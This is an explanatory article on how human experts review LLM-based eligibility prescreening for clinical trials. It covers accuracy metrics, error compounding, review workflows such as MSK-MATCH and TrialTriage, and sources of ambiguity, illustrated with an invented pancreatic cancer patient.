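# Human review of AI eligibility decisions in medicine: directing expert judgement to uncertain and ambiguous cases

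## What is an eligibility decision, and who reviews it?

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people who satisfy a written list of conditions called eligibility criteria. A patient must meet the inclusion criteria, such as a confirmed diagnosis or an age between 18 and 80, and must not meet any exclusion criteria, such as a recent heart attack. An eligibility decision is a judgement about whether a particular patient qualifies for a particular trial.

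Hospital staff have long made this judgement by reading medical records, which is slow. In the last few years, researchers have used large language models (LLMs) for part of the reading. LLMs are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions about a document. The models make mistakes and the records have gaps, so people still review the results. Having an expert reread every record would use up most of the time saved. One proposal is for experts to quickly check the matches the AI marks as confident and spend most of their time on the cases it marks as uncertain.

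### From record to enrolment

Mrs. Novak, an invented patient, is 67 and has pancreatic cancer. Her hospital is recruiting for a phase I trial, the first stage of testing a new drug in people, mainly for safety and dosage. Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity in Phase I Oncology*, describes the steps between a patient's record and a place in such a trial.

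The first step is prescreening, in which a clinical research coordinator usually compares Mrs. Novak's record with a short list of key criteria, without contacting her. Coordinators are trained staff who may go through hundreds of records for a single trial. If she looks suitable, the trial team contacts her and explains the trial, and she signs a consent form if she is interested. According to the studies Kern cites, between 55% and 80% of eligible patients who are invited accept, so refusal is not the main reason trials run short of participants.

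Formal screening follows, with a physical examination, blood tests and scans. About a quarter of patients at this stage do not qualify. Mrs. Novak passes. The investigator, the physician responsible for the trial at her hospital, confirms that she is eligible, and she enrols. The investigator may delegate the earlier steps but keeps ultimate responsibility under the good clinical practice guideline of ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials.

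AI screening systems mostly work at the prescreening step, where wrongly excluding a patient is less likely to be corrected than wrongly including one. Formal screening may still identify an ineligible patient who passes prescreening. But if a coordinator or an AI system wrongly rules Mrs. Novak out, nobody calls her or reviews her case again.

### Where the evidence sits

Kern tested a prescreening system on seven criteria like those in pancreatic cancer trials. A pathologist must have confirmed the cancer within the previous six months. The patient must be between 18 and 80 and must score 0 or 1 on the ECOG scale, which runs from 0 (fully active) to 4 (completely disabled). Bilirubin, creatinine and two liver enzymes must each be below a set limit, which for bilirubin is 1.2 mg/dL. All seven are inclusion criteria. Suppose Mrs. Novak's trial adds an exclusion criterion, a heart attack in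 the past six months.

Her age and four blood values are in database fields, so a simple query can compare them with the limits. Her diagnosis is in a pathology report. A letter from a cardiologist at another hospital dates her only heart attack to 2019, so the heart attack does not exclude her. A search for "heart attack" that ignored the date would have wrongly ruled her out. Her ECOG score is not recorded, and the closest evidence is a clinic note saying that she does her own housework and sleeps most afternoons. One doctor might score that as 1 and another as 2.

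Real records are like this on a larger scale. *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, Lozano et al., 2024) cites an estimate that over 80% of the relevant information is free text, such as progress notes, emails and radiology reports. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment from Longitudinal EHR* (2026) points out that structured data is often too coarse for complex criteria, and that the evidence for a single criterion may be scattered across documents and dates. Older software turned criteria into database queries, which could not reach most of this material. LLMs have revived interest in automatic screening because they can read it.

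### How a language model produces a label

A long illness can generate more notes than a large model can practically or cheaply process, so many systems begin by retrieving the relevant parts. In one version that Wornow and colleagues tested, software splits the notes into short passages. A small model converts each passage and each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then gives a larger model the criterion, a set of instructions, and the few passages whose numbers are closest to the criterion's.

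The larger model then answers criterion by criterion. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrialGPT, a widely used design that produces an explanation, the locations of the relevant sentences in the patient's note, and a label for each criterion. For an inclusion criterion, the label is "included", "not included", "not enough information" or "not applicable", and exclusion criteria have a matching set. Wornow and colleagues also had their models attach a certainty label (low, medium or high) to each answer.

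Jin and colleagues had three physicians check 1,015 of these criterion-level answers, which came from GPT-4. The labels were right 87.3% of the time, against 88.7% to 90.0% for the individual physicians, and about 90% of the sentences the system cited were relevant. That is close to expert level, but the patient notes in this test averaged only 89 words, so the system had very little to search. Retrieval from a real record adds further errors. Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025) warn in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* that it can lose the order of events, which a phrase like "within six months" depends on. In the study by Wornow and colleagues, outdated medications and test results were among the most common errors that clinicians noticed.

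The criterion labels are then combined into one decision about the patient. Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) state the basic rule formally in *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment*. If the patient meets any exclusion criterion, she is ineligible. If she fails any inclusion criterion, she does not match the trial either. Otherwise she is eligible.

This rule works only if every criterion has a yes-or-no answer, and Mrs. Novak's ECOG score does not provide one. The natural fix is to add a third value, "open". One clear failure still makes a patient ineligible, even if other information is missing. For example, an 84-year-old is ineligible when the age limit is 80, whatever her ECOG score. If no criterion has clearly failed but at least one is open, the case is ambiguous. A patient is eligible only if she meets every criterion. Mrs. Novak meets seven criteria and one is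 open, so her case is ambiguous.

Not every system keeps the third value. Wornow and colleagues instructed their models to answer "not met" both when a patient fails a criterion and when the notes make it impossible to tell. A missing score could therefore get Mrs. Novak rejected, and a coordinator would see the same label for her as for a bedridden patient. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) argues for distinguishing unmet criteria from missing information, and gives the example of a record that mentions a symptom but not its duration. Models can also answer "not enough information" when a reader could infer the answer, which sends people cases that did not need them. Among 26 answers that Jin and colleagues' physicians had marked as incorrect, this error was the most common, at about 31%.

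### Measuring accuracy

Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, ran an adapted TrialGPT on the records of 149 patients at one Texas centre to assess their eligibility for one trial. Experts had separately decided who was eligible, and their decisions served as the reference standard.

| | Experts: eligible | Experts: ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| **System: match** | 9 | 3 (false matches) |
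| **System: no match** | 2 (false rejections) | 135 |

Sensitivity is the share of eligible patients the system finds, here 9 of 11, or 81.8%. Specificity is the share of ineligible patients it correctly rejects, here 135 of 138, or 97.8%. Positive predictive value is the share of its matches that are correct, here 9 of 12, or 75%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is about 97%. It is close to useless here because a system that rejected everyone would score 93%.

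Positive predictive value also depends on how rare eligible patients are. In a group of 10,000 people of whom only 100 qualify, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would find about 82 of the eligible patients and add about 215 false matches, so only about 28% of its matches would be right. The system would seem much worse to a coordinator, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

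The sensitivity figure is imprecise because only 11 patients were eligible (95% confidence interval 52% to 95%), and the system used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. These counts are therefore better as an illustration than as a guide to what AI can do now. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, pooled studies published up to June 2024 and found that patient-screening tools had a sensitivity of 0.91, meaning they missed about one eligible patient in eleven. Most of the studies in their review used older machine-learning methods.

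The reference standard has errors too. Two medical experts labelled the benchmark that Wornow and colleagues used, and their agreement was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening*, Haddad, Helgeson and colleagues (2021) re-examined 25 cases in which IBM's Watson system and a human screener had disagreed about breast cancer patients. The human had made the mistake in 7 of them, so scoring the system against the human's answers would have wrongly counted those 7 disagreements as the system's errors.

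### How criterion errors compound

High accuracy on single criteria does not guarantee high accuracy on patients. Suppose a trial has 13 criteria, the AI judges each one correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent of each other. The chance that all 13 labels are right for a given patient is 0.98 multiplied by itself 13 times:

0.98¹³ ≈ 0.77

So about 23 patients in 100 have at least one wrong label. Reducing that to 5 in 100 would require about 99.6% accuracy on each criterion.

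These numbers are close to real ones. RECTIFIER, an LLM system that Unlu and colleagues evaluated for a heart failure trial, was 97.9% to 100% accurate on each of 13 criteria, according to the review *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*. Trained study staff were 91.7% to 100% accurate on the same criteria, so human errors also compound across criteria.

A wrong label on one criterion does not always change the answer for the patient, but when it does, the result is mostly a missed eligible patient. Under the strict rule, an eligible patient is matched only if all 13 labels are right, so the system would miss 23% of eligible patients. An ineligible patient who fails exactly one criterion becomes a false match only if the AI gets that criterion wrong and the other 12 right, which happens about 1.6% of the time. The chance is smaller still for patients who fail several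 criteria. Morrison and colleagues write that requiring a perfect match on every criterion excludes many people who might still be eligible. In one study they reviewed, giving more weight to the more important criteria worked better.

The 77% figure assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every criterion, which is too simple. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* compared three LLMs with human reviewers on 341 pairs of patient and trial, and found that disagreement rose with the length of the criterion. If some criteria are harder than others, the figure is slightly lower for the same average accuracy. Errors probably also cluster in patients with messy records, which raises the figure because the mistakes fall on fewer people. I would treat 77% as a rough estimate.

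### Why people review, and what it costs

Each kind of error harms someone. Of the three patients whom Syed and colleagues found to be falsely matched, two had a different form of dementia from the one being studied, and the third had a recent heart problem that the protocol excluded for safety. The two falsely rejected patients could have joined the trial. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but they cannot supply an ECOG score that nobody recorded. There is also little evidence yet from live use. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, rank eligibility assessment among the best-supported uses of AI in running trials, but found that researchers had tested it mainly on past records or in simulated screening.

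Human reviewers can also miss eligible patients (one screener at the Texas centre found fewer than half of them), and manual review is slow. Coordinators there estimated about 20 minutes a chart, which comes to roughly 50 hours for 149 patients, or four and a half hours for each of the 11 who qualified. Wornow and colleagues cite an older estimate of almost an hour per patient for late-stage cancer trials.

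### Verification and resolution

"Review" covers two jobs, verification and resolution. Verification means using a source to check an answer the AI has already given. For Mrs. Novak's diagnosis, the coordinator opens the pathology report that the system cites and checks the date. Resolution means reaching an answer where the AI gave none or marked its answer as uncertain, and it may need clinical judgement or a fact from outside the record. For her ECOG score, the coordinator has to search the other notes and, if they don't help, ask the oncologist who last saw her.

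Staff who used the Watson system both verified the facts it had extracted and settled conflicts between documents. Haddad and colleagues compared 117 cases that staff had reviewed in this way with 201 that they had not. In the unreviewed cases, the system marked conflicting facts as "unknown". Accuracy was 90.6% with human help and 87.6% without. The two groups contained different patients, so the difference only roughly indicates what the staff contributed.

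The jobs can also be hard to tell apart. In *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers AI-written explanations for the cases that their system had passed to humans, and screening time fell from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. That is enough time to read an explanation and the passage behind it, but hardly enough to search a record for something the AI overlooked. A reviewer working at that speed may be verifying a draft answer when the job was to resolve the case.

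## How do current systems divide cases between AI and experts?

Screening systems differ in which of the AI's answers take effect before a person reads them. Most current designs follow one of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the AI closes alone | What experts read | Errors an expert can still catch | Errors nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI closes confident cases | Confident matches and confident rejections | The uncertain cases | Wrong or missing answers in uncertain cases | False matches and false rejections that the AI was confident about |
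| Experts verify every match | All rejections | Every proposed match | False matches | False rejections |
| Experts review every case | Nothing | Every case, with the AI's answers filled in | Both kinds | None, if reviewers check properly |

*Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts verify the confident matches and resolve the ambiguous cases, which leaves the rejections to the AI. A designer might accept this because there can be too many rejections to read. The team tested a prototype at the University of Kentucky on 30 synthetic patients, searching the US trial registry for trials that might suit each one, about 950 per patient. The model labelled 25,192 of the 28,575 resulting patient-trial pairs "not eligible". At ten minutes a pair, reading those rejections would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly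 two years of full-time work. A hospital screening for a single trial has a far shorter list and could realistically read all of it.

### What verifying matches leaves out

RECTIFIER, the heart failure system, also left rejections to the AI. In the trial described in Mass General Brigham's *AI screening for clinical trial speeds up enrollment*, study staff briefly reviewed only the charts that the tool had judged eligible. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* gives a larger example, in which Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues tested a matching system in a study of 3,804 patients. Oncologists confirmed 17,912 of the 23,912 patient-trial pairs that the system proposed, leaving about a quarter unconfirmed. This count does not show how many suitable pairs the system never proposed.

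To count the eligible patients a system wrongly rejects, experts have to read both its matches and its rejections, as they did for the 149 patients in the study by Syed and colleagues. If staff there had read only the system's 12 matches, they could have caught all 3 false matches but would have missed 2 of the 11 eligible patients. That is a serious loss, though the centre's own manual screening missed 7 of the same 11.

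Some evidence also suggests that staff disagree with the AI most when it rejects a patient. *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (Callies, Bodinier and colleagues, 2025) describes a prescreening tool from the company Inato in which users review every case. At 30 US sites, one person per site reviewed the AI's answers for 485 patients and 36 trials. Users agreed with the AI on 87% of 7,021 criterion-level answers. They almost never overturned an answer that a patient passed a criterion, but they disagreed with about 41% of the answers that a patient met an exclusion criterion.

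Not all of those were AI mistakes. Callies and colleagues suggest that coordinators are reluctant to exclude patients without looking further, and the team had to infer some answers on individual criteria from a user's overall decision about the patient. Still, a system that rejected patients without human review would have closed many of these cases.

### What reading everything buys

Tempus, a company that matches cancer patients to trials, had nurses read every case but used AI to choose the order. *Impact of Large Language Models on Trial-to-Patient Matching Efficiency* (Rich, Salzman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 508 potentially eligible patients and one breast cancer trial. GPT-4o answered 13 questions about each patient, and the system turned the answers into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 meant the patient satisfied all 13. The nurses started with the highest-scoring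 patients.

| Scores read so far | Patients read | Hours spent | Matches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 0.9 and above | 160 | 27 | 40 |
| 0.8 and above | 351 | 59 | 57 |
| 0.7 and above | 473 | 79 | 64 |
| All | 508 | 85 | 66 |

These counts allow a rough comparison of the three arrangements on the same patients. If the AI had accepted the 21 top-scoring patients as matches without review, 7 would have been wrong. If it had rejected everyone scoring below 0.9 without review, the nurses would have saved 58 hours, but 26 of the 66 matches would have been missed. Having the nurses review every patient took 85 hours and missed no matches that they could recognise. The score measured how many questions a patient satisfied, not how sure the model was, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A better system would put more of the matches near the top, so rejecting the rest without review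 would miss fewer of them.

Research on other clinical tasks gives some support for keeping people involved throughout. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the work to the other. It also found that human-AI teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

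### MSK-MATCH

The clearest example of AI deciding the cases it is confident about is MSK-MATCH, which Rosenthal and colleagues built at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It combines an LLM with a curated knowledge base on cancer trials. The system retrieves passages from the patient's record and gives an explanation linked to the source text with every answer.

The team tested MSK-MATCH on the existing records of 731 patients, using six breast cancer trials. The records held 88,518 documents, or about 121 per patient. MSK-MATCH closed 61.9% of cases automatically and sent the other 38.1% to people. The combined workflow reached 98.6% accuracy, with 98.4% sensitivity and 98.7% specificity, which was at least as good as people alone and AI alone. The system filled in the screening form in advance for the cases it sent to people, which cut review time from 20 minutes to 43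 seconds. The average cost was $0.96 per patient-trial pair.

The accuracy figure covers the AI and its reviewers together, and implies about 14 wrong answers in 1,000 cases. If the reviewers got all 381 of their cases right, all 14 errors would be among the 619 cases the AI closed without review, an error rate of about 2.3%. Any errors by the reviewers would make the AI's rate lower, so 2.3% is roughly its maximum in this test, which is a strong result. At 98.4% sensitivity, the whole workflow missed fewer than 2 in every 100 eligible patients.

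The test was retrospective, so it cannot show how the workflow performs in a working clinic. Past records may include results that were still pending when a coordinator would have had to decide. If so, live records would have more gaps, and the share of cases needing review would probably be higher than 38.1%. Reviewers may also work differently when they have little time and their answer decides whether someone calls the patient.

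Old records also cannot show whether a correct match reaches the physician in time or whether the patient agrees to take part. Rosenthal and colleagues have designed a prospective study to measure enrolment. Other hospitals would still need to run their own tests, because all the patients came from one specialist centre and all six trials were for breast cancer.

### A time budget for 1,000 pairs

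The staff time for any of these arrangements is a simple product:

hours = pairs × share that people read × minutes per pair ÷ 60

The table applies this to 1,000 patient-trial pairs. The 20-minute and 43-second figures come from the MSK-MATCH test. The Tempus nurses averaged ten minutes (85 hours for 508 patients), and users of the Inato tool averaged nine. Where experts verify matches, the table assumes that the AI proposes 8% of pairs as matches, as the Texas system did.

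| What people read | Pairs | Time per pair | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, manually | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 333 |
| Every pair, with AI answers filled in | 1,000 | 9 minutes | 150 |
| Uncertain pairs, with no time saved on each | 381 | 20 minutes | 127 |
| Uncertain pairs, at the Tempus pace | 381 | 10 minutes | 64 |
| Proposed matches only | 80 | 10 minutes | 13 |
| Uncertain pairs, at the MSK-MATCH pace | 381 | 43 seconds | 4.6 |

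The rows mix different hospitals, trials and models, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between 4.6 and 64 hours is meaningful because the AI closes the same 619 pairs in both rows, and only the time a person spends on each remaining pair differs. Even at 64 hours, the workflow saves about 81% of the manual time. At that saving, the $960 that 1,000 pairs would cost at the MSK-MATCH rate comes to less than $4 per hour saved.

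The remaining cases may take longer than ten minutes each. The Tempus and Inato averages cover all the patients staff reviewed, including easy ones that would not reach a reviewer who receives only uncertain cases. If a person needed 12 minutes for each of the 619 closed pairs and 33 minutes for each of the 381 uncertain pairs, the average would still be 20 minutes. Closing 62% of the pairs would then remove only 37% of the work, about 124 hours, and leave 210 hours of manual reading.

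A few slow cases can also account for most of the total review time. The median review in the Inato tool took 5.5 minutes, but the mean was about 9 because some took much longer. Forty-three seconds might be enough to confirm that Mrs. Novak's ECOG score is missing, but finding the oncologist and getting a score takes longer. If one in ten of the 381 uncertain pairs needed an extra half hour for such follow-up, that would add about 19 hours to the 4.6.

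Other measurements of time saved are less dramatic. Wójcik and colleagues cite a user study in which TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6%, which would reduce 333 hours to 191, but they note that nobody has yet shown that such savings carry over to routine work at trial sites. Callies and colleagues report an improvement of over 80% for the Inato tool, but they compare it with a manual average of 50 minutes from a study published in 2012, rather than having the same staff screen the same patients both ways.

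### Review by criterion or by patient

When a system is uncertain about a patient, it can send a reviewer the whole case or only the criteria it could not settle. The difference in workload is large. The 36 trials in the Inato study had 650 criteria between them, or about 18 each. Suppose the AI settles each criterion with confidence 95% of the time, and that uncertainty on one criterion is independent of uncertainty on the others. The chance that a patient has no open criterion is then

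0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40

So 600 of 1,000 patients would need review, even though only 5% of the criteria are open. Reviewers would have to check about 10,800 answers if they covered every criterion for those patients, but only 900 if they covered just the open ones. The real numbers would be lower, because a patient's open criteria stop mattering once the patient has clearly failed another criterion.

Callies and colleagues describe an early experiment by den Hamer and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which predates ChatGPT, found only half of the eligible synthetic patients on its own. Experts working with it found all of them while checking 90% fewer criteria, and 71% of the resulting matches were correct.

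Reviewing by criterion also avoids relying on the AI for an overall verdict, which it may be bad at giving. The Inato team tried several rules for deciding eligibility from the number or percentage of criteria passed and failed, but none offered an acceptable balance between finding eligible patients and avoiding false matches. The tool therefore lets users confirm or correct the AI's answer on each criterion and decide for themselves whether the patient goes on to screening.

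The drawback is that a reviewer who sees only the unsettled criteria accepts the AI's other answers without checking them. If the system asks only about Mrs. Novak's ECOG score, the coordinator may never open the pathology report and notice that the AI misread the biopsy date. A coordinator who read the whole case would be more likely to notice. A reasonable compromise is to open the case at the unsettled criterion and keep the other answers, with their evidence, on the same screen.

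### What the reviewer needs to see

For each criterion, the interface should show the AI's label, the passage it relied on, and anything that is missing. For three of Mrs. Novak's criteria, that might look like this:

| Criterion | Label | Source passage | Missing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer confirmed by a pathologist in the past six months | Met | Diagnosis and date in the pathology report | None |
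| Heart attack in the past six months (exclusion) | Not present | Cardiologist's letter dating her only heart attack to 2019 | None |
| ECOG score of 0 or 1 | Open | Clinic note about housework and afternoon sleep | A score from her oncologist |

A reviewer who sees only a label has nothing to check it against. In an example from Callies and colleagues, GPT-4o assessed a criterion requiring lung function between 40% and 80% of the predicted value. The model correctly quoted a result of 82%, but placed it within the range and labelled the criterion as met. A reviewer can easily spot this mistake when the quotation appears next to the criterion.

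An explanation in the AI's own words protects less well than the source passage, which gives the reviewer something independent of the model's reasoning. In the study by Wornow and colleagues, clinicians found the model's reasoning coherent for 97% of its correct decisions, but also for 75% of its incorrect ones. The prototype by Leach and colleagues produces a reason for each label, and the team plans to add the report date and page number so that a reviewer can find the original text.

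The prototype handles missing information well. In one example, a synthetic patient with pancreatic cancer had completed two weeks of chemotherapy, but the trial required at least two months. The model labelled the patient "Could Be Eligible in Future" with medium confidence. It listed what the record lacked, including imaging to show whether the tumour had invaded nearby organs and a test of whether the patient could hold a breath for 20 seconds, and recommended obtaining both. A coordinator can act on that list, whereas the label "uncertain" alone would leave her to work out what to look for. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced TrialGPT 2.0, which similarly separates supporting evidence, possible incompatibilities and missing information. Kern's TrialTriage goes further by sending the investigator the ambiguous case together with the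 data needed to settle it.

"Missing" can also mean that the system failed to find information that is in the record. Callies and colleagues tested their tool on a public set of 288 patients with diabetes. It recognised more of the criteria that patients met as it retrieved more pages, but no method of selecting pages did as well as giving the model all the notes. Reviewers therefore need access to the full record, and seeing which documents the system searched would help. They also need to be able to change the answer. In interviews cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinical professionals regarded seeing the AI's reasons and being able to override it as a non-negotiable safety feature.

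## What makes a case ambiguous, and can an expert resolve it?

An AI system may mark a case uncertain for at least five reasons: a fact is missing, the record contradicts itself, a criterion is vague, a value or date is close to a limit, or the AI has misread a clear record. These cases can all look the same in a reviewer's queue, but they need different remedies. The examples below are variations on Mrs. Novak's case.

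| Source of uncertainty | Example | Remedy | Who can usually settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | No ECOG score in the record | A test or a phone call | Coordinator, by asking the treating doctor |
| Contradictory record | Two letters date her heart attack differently | A check of the original source | Coordinator |
| Vague criterion | The trial excludes "significant heart disease" | A ruling | Investigator or sponsor |
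| Value or date near a limit | Bilirubin of 1.3 mg/dL against a limit of 1.2 | A repeat measurement | Laboratory, if the protocol allows it |
| Misreading by the AI | The AI takes a suspected diagnosis for a confirmed one | An expert reading | Anyone trained to read the record |

### The five sources in practice

Missing information can affect a large share of patients. Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening*, assessed 99 patients at a memory clinic in Bonn for lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. The patients were being considered for treatment rather than a trial, but the task is much the same. Two clinicians agreed that 16 patients were eligible and 40 were not. The other 43 were "potentially eligible", meaning that nothing excluded them but essential information was missing. This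 was usually the result of a test for amyloid, the protein that lecanemab targets, which was absent from 42 of the 99 reports. An expert can't supply that result by judgement, so the patient needs a scan or a spinal fluid test, unless another clinic has already done one.

Database fields have even larger gaps. *Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record* (2013) found that structured records at five hospitals held only 35% of the data that 15 trials required. LLMs can now recover some of the missing data from free text, so the gap should be smaller today.

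Contradictions are common because the same fact appears in many documents. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had an LLM answer questions for a national heart registry from the records of 25 patients. It matched the agreed answer on 96% of the simplest questions but only 62% of questions about when something happened, where a triage note, an ambulance handover and a bill may each give a different time. Two certified registry staff agreed with each other on about 98% of all questions, which suggests that people could usually work out which document to trust. However, that average includes many easy questions, and only four questions were about timing. Carta Healthcare, which ran the study, also employs registry staff, so it has some interest in showing that they compare well with the model.

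A vague criterion is harder to resolve, because even a complete and consistent record may not show whether the patient meets it. *Managing uncertain recovery for patients nearing the end of life in hospital* describes a trial whose patients had to be deteriorating with "limited reversibility" and at risk of dying during their current hospital stay. Clinicians and research nurses found this confusing. A senior doctor can judge whether a patient meets such a criterion, but a doctor at another hospital may disagree, and the trial needs the same rule at every hospital.

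Unclear eligibility criteria are a widespread problem. Cragg, McMahon and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical trial recruiters' experiences working with trial eligibility criteria*, surveyed 823 people who recruit for UK trials. About 79% had found problems with the criteria in some trials and another 9% in most, and unclear meaning was the most common complaint. Of those who had met problems, 40% said these had led to patients being wrongly excluded and 27% to patients being wrongly included. Recruiters can ask the sponsor what a criterion means, but they differ on whether it is worth doing. Some of those interviewed for *Key issues in recruitment to randomised controlled trials with very different interventions* thought they could work out an interpretation with the main trial team, while others regarded the criteria as fixed. A ruling has an advantage over the other remedies because the team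 can write it into the AI's instructions and apply it to every later patient.

A reading near a limit can look conclusive when it isn't. Suppose a patient's bilirubin averages 1.15 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between readings. A rule based on a single reading would reject her about 31% of the time, whenever the reading was above the 1.2 limit. A repeat test gives her another chance to pass, but it does the same for patients whose average is above the limit. A patient who averages 1.25 has a 31% chance of passing on one reading and a 52% chance of passing at least once in two, so the protocol has to specify which reading counts. Dates are different. A biopsy that is a week short of the six-month limit will be too old next week, so the remedy is to move faster or repeat the biopsy.

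Some borderline values need clinical judgement to interpret. Haddad and colleagues found that the Watson system scored weakly positive hormone receptors as positive, while clinicians may treat them as negative because of how the tumour behaves.

Misreadings are the only source in which the record and the criteria are both clear, so the case isn't really ambiguous. Watson misread "T3" as bone metastases. The model that Miklitz and colleagues tested mistook a diagnosis the doctor was only considering for the main one. In the registry study, the LLM was always right about diabetes and high blood pressure, but it was right only 68% of the time about whether a patient had ever had a heart attack, which is one of the facts needed to judge eligibility for Mrs. Novak's trial. If such a case is sent to a trained reader, they can correct the mistake quickly.

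### Who should get the case

The prototype by Leach and colleagues leaves ambiguous cases to experts, but it labels cases it cannot determine "Need More Information", and many of those need a scan or a lab result. If a senior neurologist had spent ten minutes on each of the 43 potentially eligible patients in Bonn, the review would have taken about seven hours and mostly produced a list of missing tests, which software can produce. The LLM in Bonn read only the consultation reports, so a coordinator should first check the rest of the record and then arrange whatever is still missing.

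Some indirect evidence suggests that supplying a missing fact would often help more than finding a more experienced reviewer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined how often physicians disagreed when grading AI answers to health questions. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13.4%. This evidence is limited because grading chatbot answers is a different task from judging eligibility, and missing or unclear information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

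A system can only route cases this way if it gives a reason for its uncertainty. A case marked "amyloid result missing" can go to a coordinator, and one marked "meaning of 'significant' unclear" can go to the investigator.

The AI's uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to which cases are difficult for people. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians and 12 models 50 ethical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The models answered each dilemma ten times, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases. How much a model's answers varied had almost no relation to how much the physicians disagreed. Eligibility questions are usually more factual than these dilemmas, so the mismatch may be smaller. But designers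 who measure a model's certainty by repeating a question should not expect this to reveal the cases that experts would dispute.

Conversely, a model sometimes answers "not enough information" when any doctor could infer the answer from the note. Models also differ greatly in how often they identify questions that the notes do not answer. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* compared two models on 142 such questions. JEV, which chooses between fixed options without writing text, identified 56.3% of them, while Qwen Flash, a small LLM, identified 9.9% and gave a definite answer to nearly all the rest. If two hospitals use different software, the same patient's case could therefore go to a reviewer at one and not at the other.

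### What a missing fact counts as

Even when a system detects that a fact is missing, someone has to decide how that affects eligibility. Mrs. Novak's ECOG score is missing, and each of three rules in use would give her a different result.

| Rule for missing information | Where it applies | Mrs. Novak's result |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as "not met" | Most criteria in the 2018 n2c2 benchmark | Ineligible |
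| Counts in the patient's favour | *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* | Eligible |
| Stays open | Kern's TrialTriage | Ambiguous |

Treating missing information as a failed criterion can rule out every eligible patient. *OWL model of clinical trial eligibility criteria compatible with partially-known information* describes a trial for which experts had proposed 30 patients as eligible, and this rule would have rejected all 30. Keeping patients with missing information as possible candidates left 149 people, including all 30. Staff then had about five records to read for each eligible patient, which is reasonable when the alternative is to miss them all.

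Counting missing facts in the patient's favour avoids these losses but hides what is unknown. A coordinator who sees "eligible" has no reason to look for an ECOG score, so its absence may go unnoticed until formal screening.

The best rule for handling missing information probably depends on the criterion. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* describes two exceptions in the n2c2 benchmark, where patients are presumed to speak English and to be able to make their own medical decisions unless the record shows otherwise. The presumption about English is reasonable because doctors rarely write down that a patient speaks it. They usually do record a heart attack, so a patient whose thorough record doesn't mention one probably hasn't had one. *Leveraging the EHR4CR platform to support patient inclusion in academic studies* notes that hospital data often omit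 contraception, so a missing entry is very weak evidence and someone has to ask the patient. Before screening starts, a trial team could decide for each criterion whether a doctor would have recorded the fact if it were true.

These choices also affect published accuracy figures. A model that leaves Mrs. Novak's case open would be marked wrong under the first two rules and right under the third, even though its answer is the same.

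### TrialTriage

Kern designed TrialTriage to obtain missing information as part of the screening process, instead of handing the case over for someone to deal with later. It works in five steps:

1. The system receives a file of patient descriptions by email, and an LLM (Claude Sonnet 4.6) extracts the seven facts that the criteria require.
2. A fixed set of rules compares those facts with the limits and labels each patient eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. The LLM has no say in this.
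3. For each ambiguous case, the system emails the investigator and asks for the missing or unclear item. It sends a second request after 24 hours. After 48 hours without a reply, it refers the case for manual review.
4. When a reply arrives, the LLM judges whether it contains usable information. If so, it extracts the new facts and the rules run again.
5. The investigator receives the updated lists and makes the final decision on every patient.

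Kern tested the system on 90 synthetic cases, a third of them ambiguous, and it labelled all 90 correctly. He then tried the email step on six ambiguous cases, playing the investigator himself. In four, he supplied the missing facts, and the system relabelled the patients as eligible. In the other two, he replied that he did not have the information, and the cases stayed ambiguous. The email step therefore works mechanically, and it usefully keeps a case open when the reply doesn't resolve it.

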